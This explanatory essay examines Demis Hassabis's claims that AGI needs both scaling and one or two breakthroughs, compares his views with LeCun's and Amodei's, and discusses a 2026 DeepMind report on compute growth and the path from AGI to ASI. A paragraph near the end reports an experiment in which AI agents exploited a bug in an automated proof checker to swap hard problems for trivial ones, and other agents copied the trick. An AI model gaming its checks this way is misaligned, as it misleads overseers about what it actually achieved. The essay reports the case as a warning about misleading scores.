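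In January, Hassabis said that, if pushed, he would bet on one or two more breakthroughs being necessary. He came closest to saying that fewer were needed in his April interview with 20VC. He said there "might be a 50/50 chance" that something was missing that still needed a breakthrough, and he spoke of future breakthroughs "if there are any missing ones". He had become less sure that AGI needs a breakthrough at all, but he didn't lower his estimate of one or two, and he said in the same interview that "some big things" were still missing, including continual learning.

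His later explanations were about progress in general. At Stanford he said that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, had become useful, and that several advances had come sooner than he expected. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) paraphrased him as increasingly confident that the industry had found the right technical path. In October, according to InternetUA's *«Це вже скоро»* (2026), he still said that AGI would have to differ from current models by thinking consistently and proposing original ideas, both of which were on his list in January 2025.

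A long list of gaps is hard to reconcile with a short forecast. If AGI needs four separate advances, and each has an 80% chance of arriving within three years, the chance that all four arrive in time is only 41%. Some of the problems are also old; researchers were publishing on hierarchical reinforcement learning in the early 1990s. The forecast is more plausible if one advance fills several gaps or if AI speeds up the search, but Hassabis has not explained how much he relies on either.

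### The Einstein test

Hassabis has proposed a test for original invention. On 17 February 2026, at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, he suggested training an AI system with "a knowledge cutoff of say 1911" and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He thought AI was still a few years from passing this test (IISc, *FIRESIDE CHAT*, 2026).

The press has also confused this test with another version. On Lex Fridman's podcast in July 2025, Hassabis suggested a cut-off of 1900, with both special and general relativity as the target. In October 2026, 程 (2026) wrote in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* that the test Hassabis proposed in February had a cut-off of 1901 and that its target was Einstein's 1905 papers, which include special relativity. In the recorded February talk, the cut-off was 1911 and the target was general relativity.

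The cut-off date determines how much of the work is already done. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration, and Hermann Minkowski had recast special relativity as the geometry of four-dimensional spacetime. The system would still have to treat gravity as the curvature of spacetime and find the equations that govern that curvature. With a cut-off of 1900, it would also have to discover these earlier ideas.

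Kantrowitz objected that a system able to do such things would be superintelligent. Hassabis replied that Einstein did them with a human brain, so they count as human-level intelligence. That follows from his definition, but it means a system could do nearly everyone's job and still fail his test.

The test would be hard to run fairly. Far less text survives from before 1911 than large models now train on, so a model might fail only because it had too little to learn from. The organisers would also have to remove every later edition or footnote that gave the answer away. Hassabis called this "a true test of whether we have a full AGI system", which is too strong. Success would be impressive evidence of scientific originality, but it would show little about continual learning or robotics, both of which he includes in AGI.

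### The change of roles in August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, reporting to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. According to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, the change formalised Hassabis's move away from daily management and towards AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI. At the time, Google's next flagship model was months late and several senior researchers had left.

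Nolan reports no change of research policy to suggest that Kavukcuoglu is now responsible for scaling and Hassabis for new ideas, or that Google has chosen products over research. The change in leadership does affect how much weight Hassabis's words carry, because he made his statements about dividing the laboratory's effort while he was its chief executive, and he no longer runs it from day to day.

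### Between LeCun and Amodei

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta in late 2025 to start his own company, is much more doubtful about language models. "Most interesting problems scale extremely badly," he said in Singapore in April 2025. His company aims to build systems that understand the physical world, have persistent memory, reason, and plan complex sequences of actions.

That is nearly the same list as Hassabis's, but they disagree about what to do with the language model. Hassabis rejects the view that large language models are a dead end and expects developers to build the missing parts on top of them. These models have so far continued to improve as developers added new training methods and tools, which supports his view but doesn't prove that the remaining abilities can be added in the same way.

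Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects less of an obstacle. He once said that if you "eyeball the rate at which these capabilities are increasing", AGI seems likely by 2026 or 2027. When he and Hassabis appeared together at Davos in January 2026, he said AI might be better than humans at everything in one to two years, perhaps a little longer. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he based this partly on his expectation that models good at coding and AI research would help build their successors, which would speed up each new generation.

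Hassabis thought this loop might work in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer quickly. In the natural sciences, testing a prediction may require an experiment, which takes time. Choosing the question is harder still, and he suspected "one or two missing ingredients" there. Amodei thought they disagreed mainly about how fast the loop closes on coding.

Hassabis and Amodei therefore disagree less than they seem to. Amodei does not have to claim that today's methods are enough for AGI, because AI systems that do research might find whatever is missing. If they can, the number of breakthroughs still needed is a poor guide to how long AGI will take. In May 2026, Hassabis told Axios that he saw only "soft self-improvement" so far, with coding agents making engineers much more productive.

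### Could anything prove him wrong?

A critic could say that Hassabis has hedged, because he has said both that scaling could be all it takes to reach AGI and that a new idea could be needed.

Hassabis would be wrong if someone built AGI without a large foundation model, if further scaling soon stopped producing useful gains, or if AGI turned out to need five or six ideas as important as the transformer. LeCun expects the first of these, so their disagreement is substantive.

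The critic is right about the choice between scaling alone and scaling with one or two breakthroughs. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that scaling up "also involves innovation", which leaves no clear line between improving an old method and inventing a new one. For example, reasoning models supplied much of an ability that he had called missing, and he then placed them among the known techniques. If a laboratory solves continual learning by changing how it trains models, he could call that a breakthrough or more scaling. To make the claim testable, he would have to say in advance what would count as a breakthrough, such as a model that learns from months of use without forgetting what it already knew.

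The claim is more useful for deciding what a laboratory should work on. Nobody knows what AGI needs, and a laboratory that had stopped looking for new methods in 2023 would have missed reasoning models. Hassabis has also changed course before. According to TeamDay, he said DeepMind had pursued language models, AlphaZero-style systems and neuroscience-inspired designs in parallel, and moved resources when scaling began to show results.

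But uncertainty alone does not justify an equal split. Suppose scaling and new ideas are rival routes to AGI, only one of them works, and the chance of success on the right route grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. If each route is equally likely to be right, an equal split is best. If scaling is 70% likely to be right, it should get about 84% of the effort. If AGI instead needs both, and the chance of success is the product of the two square roots, an equal split is best whatever the odds. The equal split is therefore more consistent with Hassabis's bet that AGI needs both than with a simple hedge.

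The split is also vague. At the Indian Institute of Science, he described it as half his team working on immediate priorities, including support for Google's products, and half on the next frontier. That is not the same as dividing effort between scaling and innovation, and it is a split of staff, while much of the cost of scaling is compute. The two halves also compete for the same machines. In the 20VC interview, he called the cloud "our workbench" because researchers have to test a new idea at a reasonable scale to learn whether it will work in the main system.

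Hassabis also has a stake in this view. Google has enormous computing resources, and he credits its research groups with about 90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI. If progress needs both maximum scale and new ideas, his laboratory has the advantage. Readers therefore have reason to look for evidence beyond his judgement, especially on whether the missing abilities are arriving through scaling or through new methods.

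## The 2026 report "From AGI to ASI" and the evidence since

Hassabis has given most of his views on scaling in interviews, which leave little room for calculations. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) includes some calculations. All fourteen authors worked at Google DeepMind. They include Legg but not Hassabis, and the paper presents their own analysis rather than company policy.

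"From AGI to ASI" is mostly about what might follow AGI. It defines AGI as a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is close to Legg's "minimal AGI". It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem. To judge what could lead from AGI to ASI, the paper first examines what has driven progress so far, and that part bears on the argument about scaling.

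Genewein and colleagues published *From AGI to ASI* on 12 June 2026 and have revised it since. The claims below come from the 11 November version, which cites later results. *Grounded Scaling*, a June reply by two Alibaba researchers, Ding and Wang (2026), lists six bottlenecks to progress. The November version has a seventh, the difficulty of measuring general ability once systems are better than people, which Genewein and colleagues probably added after that reply.

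### Growth of about ten times a year

The authors estimate the growth of effective compute from three trends. Compute per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year for six decades, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade, and algorithmic efficiency has grown about 3 times a year. The gains multiply to 11.25, which the authors round down to 10. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each trend's share becomes visible:

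| Trend | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.5 times | 0.41 | 17% |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5 times | 0.92 | 38% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3 times | 1.10 | 45% |
| All three | 11.25 times | 2.42 | 100% |

The algorithmic figure could be too low. "From AGI to ASI" cites a newer estimate of 6 times a year, which would raise the total to 22.5 times a year and the share of algorithms to 58%. Over four years, growth of 22.5 times a year would compound to a factor of more than 250,000, compared with 10,000 for growth of 10 times a year. The 10,000 figure is the paper's projection for the end of the decade if the trend continues.

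The 45% is a share of the resulting growth, while Hassabis's equal split between scaling and innovation describes the laboratory's effort, so the figure doesn't support his split. The two shares can differ because buying more chips takes a lot of money but few researchers, and a laboratory can adopt better algorithms that others have published. To decide how to divide its staff, a laboratory would need to know how much an extra researcher would add on each side, which can't be worked out from growth shares.

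The table's categories don't match Hassabis's either. A small change that reduces the compute needed for a large training run counts as algorithmic progress in the table, but Hassabis might well put that work in the scaling half. The table also largely omits the inventions he hopes for, because its efficiency figure compares systems that reach the same level of performance, such as the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

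### Evolutions and paradigm shifts

Genewein and colleagues describe the current paradigm as a recipe in which developers pretrain a large transformer on human-produced data, fine-tune it in several stages and then freeze its parameters. The finished model can reason at length before it answers, look things up and use tools. They report "relatively broad consensus" that this recipe is not enough for AGI, though they cite no survey.

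"From AGI to ASI" calls an extension of this recipe an evolution if a large research community is already working on it with frontier-scale models. Examples include near-unlimited context, continual learning, and training agents to make robust decisions in interactive environments. The authors say that some of these evolutions will be necessary for AGI. A paradigm shift would be more drastic. It could involve a completely new architecture or optimisation method, chips that imitate neurons, or pretraining by reinforcement learning instead of prediction. The authors think such shifts are nearly impossible to forecast and will probably come once the existing recipe stops improving.

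The distinction between evolutions and paradigm shifts depends partly on how many people are working on a problem, which is a poor guide to how different the solution will be. "From AGI to ASI" discusses Mamba, an alternative to the transformer's way of handling long sequences, under evolutions, although its own example of a paradigm shift is a new architecture. World models appear in both categories. Continual learning counts as an evolution, but Legg expects it to require architectural changes. If someone solves it by replacing the transformer, it will have moved from evolution to paradigm shift.

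The authors also offer a theoretical reason to think that evolutions might be enough. It comes from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent devised by Marcus Hutter, one of the co-authors. AIXI has two parts:

- **A predictor.** It considers every program that could be generating what the agent observes. Shorter programs start with much more weight, and the predictor adjusts the weights as observations arrive.
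- **A planner.** It chooses the actions that lead to the highest expected reward, given those weights.

AIXI achieves the best possible average result over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. No computer can run it, but pretraining on a wide range of text resembles a limited version of its predictor, and the search and planning that developers add later resemble its planner. On this view, current methods already have roughly the right components.

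Genewein and colleagues say the argument is neither complete nor conclusive. It gives reason to doubt that today's recipe faces a barrier in principle, but it is much weaker evidence that the recipe will work with a feasible amount of compute, because brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing compute for modest gains.

### Small improvements and "one or two" breakthroughs

According to Genewein and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency has improved largely through many small changes, and less through a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Small changes that together tripled efficiency each year would cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 81 in four years.

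Other evidence suggests that progress comes in large steps. If efficiency tripled every year, it would take more than five years to match the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues credited to the transformer. Because that gain grows with scale, the transformer looks like one improvement among many in small experiments and like the main one in large experiments. The history of efficiency gains therefore doesn't settle whether progress comes in small steps or large ones.

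Even if it did, that would be indirect evidence about Hassabis's "one or two" breakthroughs, which concern missing abilities. Many small changes can make a model cheaper without enabling it to learn after training. But they could also add such an ability gradually, for example through a better memory store one year and a better way of updating parameters the next. AGI could then arrive without anyone being able to say which breakthrough completed it.

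Someone who regards each of the paper's three examples of evolutions as a breakthrough would say that up to three are missing, while someone who regards them all as extensions of existing work could say that none is. Genewein and colleagues give no number, and Hassabis's falls between these two. The most useful part of his claim is that at least one gap will probably need an idea bigger than the usual yearly improvements. Genewein and colleagues leave that possibility open without endorsing it.

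### What more compute can do

The paper's case for scaling starts from the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods using more computation consistently beat methods built on human expertise. Learning can be seen as a search through possible models of the world, and planning as a search through possible futures. If search is central to intelligence, a system with more compute can search further and become more intelligent.

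Genewein and colleagues then explain why this is too simple. Brute-force search fails in almost every realistic problem, including chess. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking one turn further ahead takes about 35 times the compute. Tenfold growth in compute over a year would not be enough to search even one extra turn. Chess engines became strong by ignoring most moves and evaluating positions without playing them out.

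In AI more broadly, too, built-in assumptions make a search feasible but can exclude solutions that extra compute won't recover. "From AGI to ASI" concludes that in practice continued progress requires qualitative innovations, probably together with more compute. This is close to Hassabis's bet, and the paper also explains why innovation and compute go together.

"From AGI to ASI" is more optimistic about scaling once AGI exists. It considers a scenario in which the first AGI is so expensive that only 1,000 copies can run, and models then stop improving. If capacity grew tenfold each year, 10,000 copies could run after one year and 100 million after five, or a million copies could run a hundred times faster. According to the report, it is hard to argue that this would not be ASI.

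That argument is strongest for work that many copies can do in parallel, and weaker for work in which each step depends on the last. "From AGI to ASI" leaves open how much nearly identical copies gain from working together. The argument also assumes that AGI already exists, so it is not evidence that scaling alone can produce it.

More compute might also produce more ideas, as Legg suggested in 2009. "From AGI to ASI" cites an estimate that keeping Moore's law going now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. By its calculation, if AI systems could do research, tenfold annual growth would provide 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost in a little over a year. The report acknowledges that this tenfold growth includes extra spending on hardware. Without that spending, growth is 4.5 times a year (1.5 × 3), and the same increase takes nearly two years.

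That is still much faster than training people. But artificial researchers would also have to run experiments, which take compute and time. If they were all waiting for the same machines, eighteen times as many researchers would not make eighteen times as many discoveries.

### The limit on available text

The paper cites an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Under the Chinchilla rule, a fourfold increase in compute calls for twice as much text. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, but the amount people write does not double each year. Images, audio and video extend the supply, but people may not produce those fast enough either.

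Models can generate more text, but repeatedly training models on their own unfiltered output can make them stagnate or deteriorate. "From AGI to ASI" describes a more promising method, in which a model spends extra compute to improve on its first answer and the next model is trained to produce the better answer directly. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go this way. Simulated environments can also supply more experience as compute grows. According to the report, if these methods keep pace, a shortage of data would slow progress without stopping it.

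Ding and Wang accept the tenfold growth figure but think the argument misidentifies the shortage. In their view, developers are running out of independent confirmation that generated text is true, and more compute does not supply it. AlphaZero could always find out who had won a game, but a model that writes about a company's supply chain needs someone or something to check the facts.

They make a related point about agents, which often have to complete many steps in an unreliable environment. If each step works 90% of the time, a chain of six works only 53% of the time. This assumes no retries. If the agent notices each failure and can retry each failed step once, with the same 90% chance of success, the chain works about 94% of the time. The difficulty is noticing the failures, which again requires a reliable check.

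Ding and Wang have an interest in their conclusion, because they recommend commercial supply platforms as a source of checked data and their employer runs such platforms. They still identify a weakness in the proposed remedies. Compute can easily produce good training data in mathematics and programming, where software can test an answer, but it is less clear that this works in fields where checking means waiting for an experiment or asking an expert.

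Developers have already shifted compute towards data of this kind. Genewein and colleagues write that, over the year before the November version, later training stages began to match and overtake pretraining in compute use. These stages often use synthetic reinforcement-learning tasks and carefully selected data.

This changes what "scaling" refers to. In 2022 it mainly meant training a larger model on more text. Now much of the extra compute goes into having the model practise tasks, which first required a training method that made the extra compute useful. The shift is therefore good evidence that compute and new methods depend on each other, but it makes it harder to say which of them produced a new ability.

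### The November 2026 essay and the missing abilities

In September 2026, Google and DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a forum for their own and outside researchers, according to Curi (2026) in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*. On 19 November, the institute published *What comes after AGI?* by Genewein (2026), the paper's lead author. He again treats scaling and paradigm shifts as separate routes to superintelligence, alongside better coordination between agents and AI that improves itself. He presents these routes as compounding, so progress on one can add to progress on another. According to the Greek technology site Techmaniacs, the essay also covers the tenfold yearly growth in computing power and the limits of today's language models.

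The November version of the paper offers some evidence on the abilities that Hassabis calls missing. Genewein and colleagues report that models are rapidly saturating demanding tests such as GPQA (expert-level knowledge), SWE-bench (software engineering) and FrontierMath (advanced mathematics). These results bear mainly on reasoning, and they fit the change in Hassabis's list, where the reasoning item had narrowed by January 2026 to better reasoning over long periods. Genewein and colleagues still see clear limitations in continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning, all close to items on his list. They do not say how much of the gains came from scale and how much from new methods.

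A high score can also mislead. "From AGI to ASI" describes an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Other agents copied the trick, although some objected and tried to alert the organisers. Anyone looking only at the number of problems solved would have mistaken the cheating for better reasoning.

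Original invention is harder to test. The authors class the automated proof of new theorems as creativity within concepts people have already provided. A higher kind would create a new way of thinking, as relativity did. One co-author, Alexander Lerchner, suspects that systems trained on human concepts cannot do this. The paper illustrates his hypothesis with a model trained only on knowledge from before Newton. The authors think such a model would be very unlikely to reach general relativity, but they treat the broader question as open.

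"From AGI to ASI" also treats Hassabis's Einstein test as a test for ASI, whereas he proposed it as a test for AGI. The two differ because Hassabis's definition of AGI requires the ability to discover general relativity, which is far beyond the median human, the paper's standard for AGI.

Continual learning was at the top of Hassabis's list in January 2026, and high scores in mathematics or programming would not demonstrate it either. A model can solve a problem or repair a program without changing its parameters, then lose what it learned once the context is gone. A better test would give an agent a hundred projects for the same client and measure whether it did better on the last ones than on the first.
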